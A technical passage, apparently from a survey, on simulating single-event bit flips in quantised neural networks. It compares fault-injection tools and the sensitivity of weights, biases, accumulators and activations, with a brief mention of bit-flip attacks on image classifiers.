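        mask = low if j == b-1 else 2^j          # a single 1, in bit j
        q[element] = q[element] XOR mask         # flip that bit
    return float32(float64(q) * s)               # back to a real value
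```

XOR compares two binary numbers and writes a 1 wherever they differ, so XORing a number with a mask that has a single 1 flips only the bit in that position. For example, the weight 50 is 00110010 in binary. XORing it with 01000000, the mask for bit 6, gives 01110010, or 114.

The integer type must have the same width as the number on the chip. If the program stores the 8-bit weight 50 in a 32-bit integer, flipping bit 7 gives 50 + 128 = 178, because bit 7 is an ordinary bit there. On the chip, bit 7 is the sign bit, so the same flip gives −78. The mask for that bit cannot be written as 128, which does not fit in a signed 8-bit integer. The pattern 10000000 represents −128 in that type, so the sketch uses *low* as the mask.

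Nothing clips the integer after the flip, because a chip has no clipping step between its memory and its multiplier. A quantiser with a minimum of −127 would turn a faulty −128 back into −127.

The loop is easy to read but slow on a GPU when there are thousands of faults. A faster version builds one tensor of masks and applies XOR once. When two faults fall in the same value, it has to combine their masks, because overwriting the first mask with the second would lose a fault.

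### Rounding and overflow in the 32-bit modules

A 32-bit floating-point number has 24 bits of precision, so it can represent every integer exactly only up to 2²⁴ = 16,777,216. The next integer, 16,777,217, rounds back to 16,777,216, so flipping bit 0 of an accumulator holding 16,777,216 would change nothing after the conversion to float32. This rarely matters. A sum of up to 1,024 products of 8-bit integers always stays within the exact range, and the example layer adds only 144 products. Layers with many channels can produce larger sums, but requantisation nearly always removes errors of a few accumulator steps.

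The operation also introduces small rounding errors of its own, because scaled values such as 0.05 and 0.01 have no exact binary form. A program can avoid these errors by running the convolution on integers stored as floats, such as 40 and 50 instead of 2.0 and 0.5. Each partial sum is then exact as long as it stays below 2²⁴.

Clamping in float32 can cause much larger errors at the upper limit of a 32-bit integer. The limit is 2,147,483,647, but float32 rounds it up to 2,147,483,648, so the clamp turns a very large sum into a number that does not fit in a 32-bit integer. PyTorch does not define the result of converting such a number. On ordinary x86 processors it becomes −2,147,483,648, so the neuron outputs −128 instead of 127, and ReLU then turns that into 0.

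Correct sums never get near the limit, but a flipped bias can push them there. Flipping the top bit of a bias of −20 gives 2,147,483,628, which float32 also rounds to 2,147,483,648. The sketch avoids the problem by doing the module's arithmetic in float64, which represents every integer up to 2⁵³ exactly. Clamping to 2,147,483,520, the largest float32 value below the limit, also works.

Overflow in the chip's accumulator is harder to imitate. For example, with a bias of 100 and four products that add up to −2000, the correct sum is −1900 and the output after ReLU is 0. A flip in the bias's top bit changes it to −2,147,483,548, and adding −2000 takes the sum below the lowest 32-bit integer. Many accumulators wrap around, which gives 2,147,481,748 and an output of 127. The formula of Vinck and colleagues clamps instead, which gives −128 before ReLU and 0 after it. Clamping suits a chip whose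 accumulator stops at its limits, but for one that wraps, the o32 module has to keep the lowest 32 bits of the sum and read them as a signed integer.

### Fused layers

Networks often follow a convolution with batch normalisation, which shifts and rescales each channel, and then with ReLU. A chip usually merges all three into one step. It builds the normalisation into the weights and bias beforehand:

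$$w' = \frac{\gamma\, w}{\sigma}, \qquad b' = \beta + \frac{\gamma\,(b-\mu)}{\sigma}$$

Here μ and σ are the channel's stored mean and standard deviation, and γ and β are the scale and shift that the network learned. A simulation also has to fold normalisation into the weights before it adds fault nodes. If it leaves normalisation as a separate step, the o32 node receives a sum that the chip never computes, and the w8 node flips bits in weights that the chip never stores.

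The o32 node belongs before ReLU and the o8 node after it, because the chip applies ReLU while it requantises the accumulator. Suppose the correct stored output is 10 and bit 7 flips in output memory. The stored number becomes −118, and the next layer reads it as −11.8. If the o8 node came before ReLU, ReLU would change −118 to 0 and make the fault look much milder. Some chips store ReLU outputs as unsigned integers because they are never negative. On those chips the same flip gives 138, so the module has to use the unsigned range.

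In networks with residual connections, one layer's output feeds two or more later operations. If the chip's memory holds a single copy of that output, a flip in it affects all of those operations, so the o8 node has to come before the branch. A flip in the i8 module of one of the later layers changes only that layer's input.

### One image or a whole batch

Researchers usually run many images at once to save time, which adds a batch dimension to every activation tensor but leaves the weights and biases the same size. With a batch of 100 images, flipping a bit in one accumulator changes the sum for one image, while flipping a bit in a weight affects all 100.

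This can distort an experiment without an error message. If the program takes the tensor shapes from a batch of 100, it counts 100 times too many activation bits in the example layer, and the share of bits in the weights and biases falls from 2.6% to 0.03%. If it also draws ten faults per pass, each image gets only about a tenth of an activation fault on average, although the user may think each gets ten.

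One solution is to run one image at a time, which is slow. Another is to draw separate activation faults for each image and accept that all images in a batch share the same weight faults. Sharing weight faults is realistic for a fault in weight memory but not for a flip in a temporary copy of a weight.

### Checking the node without faults

Before injecting any faults, the programmer should run the network with all the fault nodes in place and an empty fault list. The output should match bit for bit the output of the same network without fault nodes. A mismatch points to a mistake in the integer conversion.

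A comparison with an ordinary fake-quantised network is less strict. Only the o32 module rounds each sum to a whole accumulator step, so a sum that falls almost exactly between two output values can round differently in the module and the ordinary network. PyTorch's rounding function also rounds exact halves to the nearest even integer, so 10.5 becomes 10, while some chips round it to 11.

An empty run cannot reveal a node that flips the wrong bit, so the programmer can also inject faults with known results, such as the flips in the worked neuron, and compare the outputs with the hand calculation. The programmer can also check that the stored weights are the same before and after the run, in case the node has altered the originals instead of a copy.

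Scale factors need to stay fixed while the faults are active. When Vinck and colleagues trained networks with faults switched on, their framework kept recalculating the scale factors, and the huge errors from 32-bit flips made the scale factors unstable. For that experiment, they turned off the fault nodes in the b32 and o32 modules and assumed that the hardware would protect those values.

### Forward hooks

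Many tools use forward hooks to avoid rebuilding the layers. A forward hook is a function that PyTorch calls when a layer has finished, and it can change the layer's output before the next layer runs. RSim Research Group's *PyTorchFI* uses hooks to corrupt neurons, the individual values in a layer's output. It corrupts weights without hooks, because weights already have values before the run.

*Large-Scale Application of Fault Injection into PyTorch Models* (Gräfe, Sha and colleagues at Intel, 2023) describes PyTorchALFI, an extension for large experiments. It generates all the faults before the first inference and stores them as a matrix with one column per fault. For a neuron fault, the rows give the image in the batch, the layer, the channel, the position, and the bit to flip. The number of columns is images × passes through the data × faults per image, so 10,000 images, three passes and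 five faults per image need 150,000 columns. Researchers can reload the matrix to test a modified network on exactly the same faults. The user must also choose whether a fault lasts for an image, a batch or a whole pass through the data, which settles the batch question above.

These tools use "output" differently from the five-module scheme. The hook sits on the convolution, before the activation function, so it changes the layer's finished sum, which a quantised chip would hold in the 32-bit accumulator. In a floating-point network, however, the hook flips bits of a float, and exponent flips can cause far larger errors.

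*MRFI* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) adds a quantiser to the hook. The quantiser converts the tensor to integers, passes them to the fault code and converts them back, as the Q and DQ halves do in the tool of Vinck and colleagues. The user sets up an experiment in a text file instead of changing the network's code, and can target single bits, neurons, channels or layers. A "selector" picks the positions, an "error model" changes the values there, and an optional "observer" compares the result with a clean run. MRFI can inject faults into activations and weights, and weight faults can be transient or permanent. Its creators have also compared its faults with those from an architecture simulator.

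Huang and colleagues chose hooks because replacing a layer requires knowing how it works, and users write many kinds of their own layers. This is a fair objection to the five-module method, which needs a separate wrapper for each type of operation. Hooks are more convenient, but they expose only a layer's inputs and outputs.

*enpheeph* (Colucci, Steininger and Shafique, 2022) is built for large numbers of simultaneous faults. It uses hooks to apply a mask to a layer's weights or output, as in the pseudocode above. Colucci, Steininger and Shafique measured less than 20% extra running time with 100,000 faults at once, at least ten times less overhead than the other tools they tested. Hooks also save memory, because removing them restores the original network without a backup copy. Users can write their own code to target anything other than weights and outputs.

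Readers should treat the comparison tables in these papers with some caution. Colucci and colleagues list PyTorchFI as supporting only "stuck-at" faults, which fix a value in place, while Huang and colleagues list it as supporting faults on quantised data. A user who needs a particular kind of flip should test that flip on a small tensor first.

### Why a hook on an integer layer misses the accumulator

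A hook on a fake-quantised convolution can flip bits in the accumulator, provided it runs before the output quantiser. The convolution's output is a real number, so the hook divides it by the product of the input and weight scales, flips a bit of the resulting integer, and multiplies by the same product. The o32 module does the same calculation.

This is impossible in PyTorch layers that compute in real integers. Such a layer makes one call to a compiled routine, which adds up the products in 32 bits, requantises the sum, and returns 8-bit outputs. The hook runs only after the routine returns. For the worked neuron, it receives 10, and the accumulator value of 2000 no longer exists. Many other sums would also have produced 10, and the same flip changes the output for some of them but not others, so the output alone does not determine what the flip would have done.

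The hook can still flip bits in the 8-bit output. It could also recompute the accumulator from the layer's inputs and weights, but that repeats the layer's computation, so the program might as well replace the layer with the five modules.

### Rewriting the graph

PyTorch's torch.fx toolkit records a model's operations as a graph. A program can insert a fault node after any recorded operation and then generate a new model that runs the edited graph. Fault nodes can therefore corrupt the results of operations that layer hooks miss because they don't belong to a layer object, such as the addition in a residual connection. In a fake-quantised network, they can corrupt inputs, accumulators and outputs. To corrupt weights and biases, the program must first replace each layer with a function call that takes them as separate inputs.

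The method has two main limits. torch.fx normally records a model by running its code with placeholders instead of real data, so it fails if the code chooses between branches based on a tensor's values. It also cannot insert nodes inside a compiled routine, so it cannot corrupt the accumulator of an integer layer either.

InjectTF applies the same idea to TensorFlow. *Fault Injectors for TensorFlow* (Beyer, Morozov and colleagues, 2020) describes how the tool copies a network's graph and wraps each operation of a chosen type, such as addition or multiplication, in code that corrupts its result. Beyer and colleagues used it on a traffic-sign classifier whose activation function consists of several small operations. Faults in the additions reduced accuracy more than faults in the multiplications, even though the network had fewer additions. They attribute this to the last addition in the activation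 function, which produces each layer's final output. An injector that treated each layer as one block could not have separated the effects of addition faults from those of multiplication faults.

### Reusing stored layer outputs

TensorFlow 2 encourages programmers to build networks from whole layers instead of single operations, so Beyer and colleagues wrote a new tool, InjectTF2. It runs the network once up to the chosen layer and saves that layer's output for every image. Each experiment then flips bits in the saved values and runs only the rest of the network, which saves a lot of time when the chosen layer is near the end.

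The saved outputs can take 100 GB or more. The first layer of VGG16, an image classifier that the team tested, produces 64 maps of 224×224 values for each image. At four bytes per value, the outputs for the 5,000 images in their sample take about 64 GB. InjectTF2 can corrupt the output of only one layer at a time, and the 2020 version works only with networks whose layers form a single chain. A PyTorch user could also save layer outputs with the five-module method when only late layers have faults, but a fault list covering the whole network would need a different saved tensor for each starting layer.

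### A fault layer for Brevitas

Brevitas, Xilinx's library for training quantised networks, wraps PyTorch's normal layers in quantisers and, like the tool of Vinck and colleagues, does the convolution in floating point. Noto (2025), in *Improved robustness of FPGA dataflow accelerators for Convolutional Neural Networks*, adds a fault layer that users can place between the other layers.

Noto first put the fault layer directly after the convolution, then moved it after the activation function because he expected ReLU to hide some of the errors and make the network seem more robust than it is. This reasoning holds for faults in the stored output, which the chip writes after ReLU, but not for faults in the accumulator, many of which ReLU also hides on the chip. The final version therefore models only faults in the stored outputs, which are also the next layer's inputs.

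The layer also replaces whole values instead of flipping single bits. It picks each value with a set probability, adds a random integer to it, and keeps the remainder after dividing by the number of possible values. The result is equally likely to be any value in the range, which for an 8-bit output amounts to flipping four bits on average. This causes much larger errors than a single flip. For an unsigned output of 10, a random bit flip changes the value by about 32 steps on average, while Noto's replacement changes it by about 118. Results from this layer are therefore pessimistic for single-event upsets that affect the same number of values.

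During training, Noto's layer passes back a gradient of zero for every corrupted value, so the error in that value does not directly influence the weight updates. The programmer has to choose a gradient rule for any fault node used in training, because neither rounding nor XOR has a useful gradient.

### Which tools are still maintained

PyTorch planned to delete its old quantisation module, *torch.ao.quantization*, in version 2.10, or later if something prevented it, but the module's functions were still public in May 2026. In version 2.13, PyTorch began to warn users who create tensors in its 8-bit and 32-bit quantised types. Version 2.14 followed in September (PyTorch, 2026).

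These changes affect the real integer layers most. According to a PyTorch migration plan, three of the four older ways of quantising a model rely on these special tensor types. The fourth, PT2E, uses ordinary tensors, and the developers decided to move it to a separate library, torchao. They recommend PT2E mainly for static quantisation, which fixes the scale factors before the network runs, as the fault nodes require. PT2E represents the quantise and dequantise steps as separate operations in the graph, so a program can insert an XOR between them. It does not add a 32-bit accumulator after the convolution, so the programmer still has to write the o32 module.

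A fault node like the one in the pseudocode needs only ordinary float and integer tensors, so the planned deletions should not break it. The plan also keeps the existing fake-quantisation modules in PyTorch so that torchao can import them.

The injection tools are mostly research code released with a paper. The table lists the sites where each one can inject faults and its latest version or publication date.

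| Tool | Sites | What it changes | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vinck and colleagues | all five | one bit of an 8-bit or 32-bit integer | paper from 2025, no code linked |
| PyTorchFI | weight, layer output | values or bits, with limited support for quantised data | version 0.6.0, copyright 2021 |
| PyTorchALFI | weight, layer output | values or chosen bits | open source, 2023 |
| MRFI | weight, activations | bits or values, in integers or floats | open source, 2023 |
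| enpheeph | weight, layer output, custom targets | bits, through a mask | open source, 2022 |
| Noto's Brevitas layer | output after activation | whole values | thesis from 2025 |
| torch.fx | any tensor between recorded operations | whatever the inserted node does | part of PyTorch, in active development |
| InjectTF2 | output of one layer | one bit of a stored value | open source, 2020 |

Only PyTorch, with torch.fx, and torchao (*Welcome to the torchao Documentation*, 2026) show clear signs of continuing work. PyTorchALFI builds on its own copy of PyTorchFI, so fixes to the original do not reach it automatically. Anyone using an older tool should expect to repair it for a current version of PyTorch and to rerun the no-fault check after each upgrade.

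## Corrupting only the stored weights

The weights already have their values when the program loads the model, so a short loop around the finished network is enough to corrupt them. Fault nodes, by contrast, need a wrapper around every type of layer.

### The procedure

Ruospo, Pappalardo and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability of Deep Neural Networks*, describe the usual loop. They run the fault-free network on the test images and save its predictions. Then, for each fault, they corrupt a weight, run all the images again, compare the new predictions with the saved ones, and remove the fault. For a quantised network the loop looks like this, where W holds the 8-bit integer weights and mask(j) is an 8-bit number with a single 1 in bit j:

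```
reference = predict(model, test_images)
for each trial:
    faults = random list of different (layer, element, bit) addresses
    for (layer, element, j) in faults:
        W[layer][element] = W[layer][element] XOR mask(j)
    faulty = predict(model, test_images)
    record accuracy(faulty), and where faulty differs from reference
    for (layer, element, j) in faults:
        W[layer][element] = W[layer][element] XOR mask(j)   # restore
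```

The last two lines repeat the flips, which restores the weights exactly without a backup copy. A fake-quantised network computes with floats, so the program also has to multiply the corrupted integers by the scale factor and write the results into the layer before each run.

As with fault nodes, the scale factor must stay fixed. Many quantisers calculate it from the largest weight in a layer or channel. Suppose that weight is 127 and a flip in its sign bit turns it into −1. If the quantiser then runs again, it calculates a smaller scale factor from the new maximum and rounds all the other weights to a new grid. On the chip, the same fault changes only that one weight.

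Ruospo and colleagues used stuck-at faults, which hold a bit at 0 or 1, instead of flips. Weights do not change during inference, so a stuck bit either matches the stored bit and does nothing, or has the same effect as a flip. They sampled 37,684 such faults in a small digit classifier and ran 37 images for each. At 47 milliseconds per image, that takes about 18 hours, and roughly half of that time is spent on faults that cannot change anything, which flipping bits would avoid.

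### The event it stands for

A flip that stays in place for the whole test set corresponds to a persistent fault in weight memory. Ruospo and colleagues note that weights are read-only data, so flips accumulate while the program runs, and that cheap embedded devices may leave out error-correcting memory because it needs extra circuitry and power.

The number of flips depends on how often the device reloads its weights. If each memory cell flips at random at an average rate λ, and the device reloads the weights after a time T, the probability that a given bit is wrong just before the reload is

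$$p = \frac{1 - e^{-2\lambda T}}{2}$$

If each stored bit flips at rate λ and the weights are reloaded at intervals of T, the probability that a bit is wrong just before a reload is about λT when λT is small, so reloading twice as often roughly halves the expected number of wrong bits. As λT grows, the probability levels off at one half because a second flip in the same cell undoes the first.

Kučerák, Breier and Hou (2026) produced faults that persist in this way on a commercial chip. In *Characterizing the Fault Response of the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2*, they fired single electromagnetic pulses at a USB accelerator running image classifiers. At the most sensitive spots, 18 to 31% of the pulses cut accuracy to below 5%, and it stayed there until they reloaded the model. Pulses had this effect about as often when the device was idle with a model loaded, although an idle device has no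 running sums to corrupt. The device gives no access to its internal memory, so the experiment could not show whether the pulses had corrupted the weights or other loaded data, such as the compiled program.

### SPINE: adding flips until the network errs

In *SPINE*, Guimarães, Kersz and colleagues (2026) inject weight faults into the compiled program that the device runs. They compile a quantised network for an Arm Cortex-M3, a small processor for embedded devices, and record the memory addresses of each layer's weights. Their tool then uses a debugger to flip bits at those addresses without changing the program's code.

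The tool works on one layer at a time. It flips one random bit, runs the network on every image in the dataset, and compares the outputs with those of the fault-free program. If they all match, it leaves the flip in place and adds another. If any output differs, it logs the combination of flips, reloads the clean weights and starts again, until the layer has caused 100 mispredictions. This imitates a device whose memory accumulates bit flips between reloads.

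Guimarães and colleagues tested three networks with between 840 and 3,744 weights, which sort satellite images into six kinds of land cover. The layers nearest the input caused the most mispredictions per flip. The number of flips a layer tolerates also depends on the size of the dataset, because a single wrong output ends a round. If a set of flips changes one prediction in 1,000, there is a 90% chance that it changes none in a run on 100 images, but it almost always changes at least one in a run on 10,000.

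Guimarães and colleagues also compared giving each 4-bit weight its own byte with packing two weights into one, on a processor that addresses memory in whole bytes. The packed layout failed after fewer flips, and they conclude that packing makes a network less reliable. But the unpacked layout takes up twice the memory, so radiation hits it twice as often. If flips in the unused half of each byte are harmless, both layouts take the same number of damaging hits per hour, and the unpacked one is no more reliable.

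Guimarães and colleagues also found that in the 8-bit networks, most mispredictions came from flips in the low bits, while flips in the sign bit rarely caused a misprediction and tended to crash the program instead. This is hard to explain, because a sign-bit flip changes a weight by 128 steps, more than any other flip, and a program that only multiplies by the weight has no obvious reason to crash. They give no mechanism, and the cause may be specific to their compiled program, so this evidence alone is not enough reason for other designers to protect the low bits first.

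### SANAI: every bit can flip

An experiment can corrupt the whole memory at once instead of adding flips one by one. Rahaman, Lobo and colleagues (2026), in *SANAI*, treat weight memory as a channel in which each stored bit flips independently with the same probability p, whatever the cause. This describes the memory at one moment, and the formula above relates p to the time since the last reload.

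At p = 1%, an average of about 369 of the example layer's 36,864 weight bits are wrong. An 8-bit weight stays intact with probability 0.99⁸, or about 92%. At p = 8%, only about half of the weights stay intact.

The same percentage can mean something different in another paper. *RAPID-DNN* (2026), a method for dividing a network between devices, selects each weight with a set probability and flips exactly one bit in each selected weight. At 1%, this flips only about 46 bits in the example layer, an eighth as many.

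Rahaman and colleagues use their model to test a protection scheme that hides error-correcting check bits inside the weights. Unprotected ResNet-18, an image classifier, does no better than random guessing on small photographs in ten classes by p = 8%, but with protection it still scores 93% at p = 12%. Unprotected ResNet-50, a larger classifier, tolerates a far lower p. On ImageNet, a harder set of photographs in 1,000 classes, it stays close to its normal accuracy only up to p = 2 × 10⁻⁷, or about 40 wrong bits among its roughly 200 million.

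The protected results rest on the favourable assumption that errors hit only the layers the scheme protects, and not the layers that carry the check bits. Real memory faults would hit both. The experiments with language models also leave two large weight matrices, the embedding and the output head, free of faults.

Searching for the most damaging flips measures how much harm an attacker could do, rather than the effect of random faults. In *Bit-Flip Attack*, Rakin, He and Fan cut the accuracy of an 8-bit ResNet-18 on ImageNet from 69.8% to 0.1% with 13 chosen flips, while 100 random flips lowered it by less than 1%.

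### What the shortcut saves

Corrupting only the weights does not change the network's graph. A pass through the corrupted network takes as long as a fault-free one because it has none of the extra conversions that fault nodes add to every layer.

One corrupted model can also be used for every image. Bires and colleagues explain that a weight's value does not depend on the input, whereas the value that an activation fault corrupts differs from image to image. Because all the images are supposed to share a weight fault, an experimenter can run large batches without the problems that batches cause for activation faults.

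Experiments are easy to repeat because a random seed or a list of addresses is enough to recreate the faults, and the program can save the corrupted weights as an ordinary model file for others to run. Gräfe and colleagues' tool also records every corrupted value before and after its flip. Easy repetition is useful because a team that retrains its network has to run the tests again. Ruospo and colleagues warn that any small change to a model, even a weight update, can change its reliability.

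The time saved makes detailed surveys practical. To decide which layers to protect, Rahaman and colleagues flip 2% of the bits in one layer at a time and measure the loss of accuracy. For their largest vision model, with about 86 million parameters, preparing the whole protection scheme takes a few minutes, most of it spent on these tests.

SPINE injects bit flips into the deployed program instead of the PyTorch model. A fault node exists only in the PyTorch model, so it cannot reveal faults that depend on the compiled code or the memory layout.

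Testing many different weight faults takes more inferences than testing as many activation faults, because each pass over the test images covers only one set of weight faults. In *Towards a Safety Case for Hardware Fault Tolerance in Convolutional Neural Networks*, the activation experiments covered 200 times as many different sets of faults as the weight experiments, with a fifth of the inferences.

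### Weight flips as a stand-in for other faults

Corrupting only the stored weights takes little compute. Using it to measure robustness in general assumes that weights hold most of the bits, that they are exposed for longest, that faults elsewhere cause similar errors, and that weight flips at least rank networks and protections in the right order.

The weights' share of the bits depends on the network. They make up 2.5% of the bits in the example layer but 96% in a deeper layer with many channels and a small map. Guimarães and colleagues focus on weights because, they say, weights dominate the memory a quantised network uses during inference. But their input images have 32×32 pixels with four channels, or 4,096 bytes at one byte per value. Their largest network has only 3,744 weights, so a single image takes up more memory than all the weights.

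Exposure time is a better argument, because weights in unprotected memory collect flips for as long as the program runs.

Error-correcting memory reverses this, making temporary values more exposed than stored weights. Ruospo and colleagues acknowledge that injecting faults into memory is relevant only if the memory lacks this protection, or if several bits flip in the same word and defeat it. *NAPER* (2025), a scheme that protects stored weights and biases with redundant models, leaves faults in logic circuits and temporary results to other methods. The same limit is sensible for weight-only experiments.

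### The largest error a weight flip can cause

Even where weights collect most of the flips, the errors they cause differ in size from those in an accumulator. A layer uses each weight once in each sum. If a flip changes a weight by Δw, and that weight multiplies an input x, the sum changes by Δw·x. One flip changes an 8-bit weight by at most 128, and a signed 8-bit input is at most 128 in magnitude, so

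$$|\Delta w \cdot x| \le 2^7 \cdot 2^7 = 2^{14} = 16{,}384$$

With signed inputs, a single weight flip changes the sum by at most 16,384, which is 82 output levels in the worked neuron, where M = 0.005. Unsigned inputs go up to 255 and raise the limit to 32,640. A flip in accumulator bit j changes the sum by 2^j. Flips in bits 15 to 31, which are 17 of the 32, therefore change it by at least 32,768, more than any single weight flip can.

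Flipping more weight bits does not reproduce the largest accumulator errors. Matching a flip in accumulator bit 20 would take at least 64 weight flips in the same sum, even if each had the largest possible effect and all acted in the same direction. Replacing all 144 weights in one of the example layer's kernels would change the sum by at most 144 × 255 × 128, or about 4.7 million, while a single flip in accumulator bit 23 changes it by 8.4 million.

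Clipping hides much of this difference, so comparing outputs is fairer. The worked neuron's four weights have 32 bits in total, as many as its bias or its accumulator. The table counts the outcomes of flipping each of these bits on its own. The correct output is 10, and exact halves round to the nearest even number, as in PyTorch.

| Flipped bit is in | Output stays 10 | Output changes to another value from 1 to 126 | Output is 0 after ReLU | Output is 127 |
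|---|---|---|---|---|
| the four weights | 7 | 21 | 4 | 0 |
| the bias | 7 | 8 | 1 | 16 |
| the final accumulator | 7 | 8 | 1 | 16 |

The highest output from any weight flip is 74, which occurs when flipping the sign bit of the third weight changes it from −10 to 118. Half of the accumulator flips give an output of 127. A network that tolerates weight flips well can therefore still fail when bits flip in its accumulators.

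The gap is narrower in layers with a larger M, because a weight flip can change an output by up to 2¹⁴ × M levels. If M is above about 0.016, this exceeds 255 levels, enough to push an output from one end of its range to the other. Layers that add up only a few products tend to have a larger M because their sums are smaller.

### Errors that recur

An accumulator flip cannot reproduce the effect of a weight flip, because it changes one output for one image, while a wrong weight can corrupt a whole channel for every image.

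Reproducing the effect of a weight flip with accumulator flips would take a separate set of flips at every position. In the worked neuron, flipping bit 6 of the first weight raises the sum from 2000 to 4560. Making the same change directly in the accumulator would mean flipping bits 9, 10 and 12. At the next position, the same weight multiplies a different input, so the error has a different size and reproducing it would take different flips.

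Vinck and colleagues' tool can flip weight bits through its w8 nodes, but it chooses new bits before each forward pass. To simulate a persistent fault, the user has to keep the same weight address in the fault list for every pass.

Memory faults and transient faults can produce the same mean accuracy while affecting devices differently. Suppose memory faults leave nine devices out of ten at 90% accuracy and the tenth at 10%, for an average of 82%. The tenth device is useless until someone reloads its weights. Transient faults could give the same average by making every device slightly less accurate. Experiments on weight faults should therefore report how accuracy varies between corrupted models as well as the mean.

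### Ranking protections

Testing with only weight flips can also rank protections wrongly. Running every inference twice and comparing the answers detects most accumulator flips that change the prediction, but it can't detect a wrong weight, because both runs use it and give the same wrong answer. Reloading the weights regularly corrects flipped weights but doesn't protect against accumulator flips. An experiment that flips only weights would therefore make reloading look excellent and running twice look useless.

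*Evaluating Different Fault Injection Abstractions on the Assessment of DNN SW Hardening* (Esposito, Guerrero-Balaguera and colleagues, 2024) compared how two fault injection methods rank three software protections that limit the size of activations, using three image classifiers. One method flipped weight bits in PyTorch. The other held bits at 0 or 1 in the registers and arithmetic units of a graphics processor while it ran the network. The ranking of the protections changed completely between the two methods.

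The benefit of protection also depended on where the faults occurred. In LeNet5, a small digit classifier, about 30% of weight faults had no effect on the output, and protection raised this share to as much as 90%. Adaptive Clipper, the most effective protection against those weight faults, improved the share by only 1.48% when the faults were in registers. Weight faults never crashed the program, but up to 47.5% of register faults did in MobileNetV2, a network designed for phones.

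The register faults in this comparison were permanent, so each one could corrupt many calculations. The experiment shows that conclusions from weight flips may not hold for faults in a graphics processor, but it does not separate the effect of a fault's location from that of its duration. Speed remains a strong argument for weight flips. The PyTorch experiments took about 3 hours on a cluster, and the graphics processor experiments took about 96 hours on one workstation.

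### Whether "weights" includes biases

Some experiments count biases as weights and others do not. *NAPER* includes both in the stored parameters it protects, while the model of Rahaman and colleagues counts only weights, each with the same small number of bits. This matters because the limit of 2¹⁴ does not apply to a 32-bit bias. A flip in a bias can change a sum by up to 2³¹, like a flip in an accumulator, and it also persists and affects the whole channel, like a flip in a weight.

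Biases hold only 1,024 of the example layer's 37,888 parameter bits, or 2.7%, but that is too many to ignore. An experiment that flips ten random parameter bits in this layer has a 24% chance of hitting at least one bias. Vinck and colleagues found biases more sensitive than the 8-bit tensors, so a few such hits can dominate the average.

A loop over all the parameters of a fake-quantised PyTorch model normally picks up the biases too, often as 32-bit floats. As with weights, flipping bits of the float gives the wrong faults. The worked neuron's bias is 0.05, and flipping the top exponent bit turns it into 1.7 × 10³⁷, although the largest bias that the chip's 32-bit integer can represent at this scale is about 1.07 million. The other 31 flips in the float are far too mild, and none of them pushes the output to 127, whereas 16 of the 32 flips in the chip's integer bias do. The program therefore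 has to convert each bias to a 32-bit integer at the accumulator's scale before flipping its bits, and should report bias faults separately from weight faults.

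## Which tensors proved most sensitive in experiments

In the worked example, half of all accumulator flips push the neuron's output to 127, while no weight flip does. A whole network might still tolerate such errors, because thousands of other neurons contribute to the answer and later layers can mask them. Several teams have tested this by flipping bits in trained networks and measuring the damage for each kind of tensor.

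### Vinck and colleagues' two networks

Vinck and colleagues injected faults into two quantised networks that sort small images into ten classes. The smaller, CCDF, recognises the handwritten digits of MNIST and has two convolutional layers, a dropout layer (which does nothing during inference) and a fully connected layer. The larger, MobileNetV2, classifies the colour photographs of CIFAR-10. Earlier studies had measured how likely a single flip is to change an answer, but Vinck and colleagues wanted to know how accuracy falls as more flips hit the same inference. In the abstract of a 2024 conference talk, they name particle accelerators and deep-space missions as target environments.

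Each experiment was run three times. In the first experiment, the tool flipped randomly chosen bits anywhere in the network, and the number of flips was raised step by step. Accuracy fell in both networks and then levelled off at 10%, the accuracy of guessing among ten classes. According to the abstract, CCDF tolerated 25 flips per inference at a 1% loss of accuracy, and MobileNetV2 tolerated 50.

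Those are large numbers of errors for a single image. In the example layer, about 18% of random flips set an output value to its maximum. If the same proportion held for CCDF, 25 flips would produce four or five such outputs per image, and the network would still correctly classify nearly all the images it normally gets right.

In the second experiment, the tool injected faults into one module at a time. The modules hold very different numbers of bits, so Vinck and colleagues compared them at equal fault rates. In both networks, the 32-bit modules (bias and accumulator) were more sensitive than the 8-bit modules (inputs, weights and outputs). The sensitivity ranking of the 8-bit modules differed between the two networks.

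They attribute this to the unused high bits of the 32-bit integers. Vinck and colleagues also note in their slides that requantisation clips the errors from flips in those bits. Clipping evidently does not remove enough of the damage to make the 32-bit modules as robust as the others.

### What an equal fault rate compares

At a given fault rate, every bit in a module is equally likely to flip, but in some modules many more bits affect each output value than in others. The table gives the number of these bits for the example layer and for a 3×3 depthwise convolution, a type of layer in MobileNetV2 where each output channel depends on only one input channel.

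| Module | Bits behind one output value, example layer | Bits behind one output value, depthwise layer |
|---|---|---|
| Weight | 1,152 | 72 |
| Input | 1,152 | 72 |
| Bias | 32 | 32 |
| Accumulator | 32 | 32 |
| Output | 8 | 8 |

If all bits flip at the same low rate, an output value in the example layer is 36 times as likely to be affected by a flipped weight bit as by a flipped accumulator bit. Flips in the 32-bit modules still did more harm in the experiment, so one accumulator flip must be much more damaging, on average, than one weight flip.

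The comparison with the 8-bit output is less clear-cut, because some of the accumulator's extra sensitivity comes from its width alone. Each accumulator becomes one output value but has four times as many bits, so at an equal fault rate per bit it receives four times as many bit flips.

Each output value depends on one 32-bit bias and one 32-bit accumulator. The example layer has one bias for every 1,024 accumulators, but each bias feeds 1,024 outputs, so at the same fault rate per bit, flips in either reach the same number of output values on average.

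The table also suggests why the sensitivity ranking of the 8-bit modules might change from one network to another. In the example layer, the weights and the inputs each contribute 144 times as many bits to an output value as the value itself contains, but in the depthwise layer they each contribute only nine times as many. A network's mix of layers could therefore determine which 8-bit module looks most sensitive. Vinck and colleagues did not test this.

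### What two small networks leave open

CCDF and MobileNetV2 differ in size, architecture and dataset, so the experiment cannot show which of these differences changed the sensitivity ranking of the 8-bit modules. Both networks have only ten classes. A network with 1,000 classes has many more wrong answers close to the right one, so it might tolerate fewer errors.

Error bars from three repetitions are also wide. The 95% confidence interval extends about 2.5 standard deviations to either side of the mean, so it can easily hide modest differences between the 8-bit modules. The gap between the 32-bit and 8-bit modules is more reliable because it appeared in both networks and the arithmetic clearly explains it.

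Because the tool sampled new faults before every forward pass, the results for weights and biases apply to brief flips in working copies, not to lasting faults in memory.

### Stored biases against stored weights

A later experiment tested lasting flips on more networks. *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues, 2026) is mainly about sabotage, but it starts with random bit flips in six convolutional networks with between 22,600 and 23.5 million parameters. The weights were 8-bit integers, and the biases had higher precision, as in most quantised networks.

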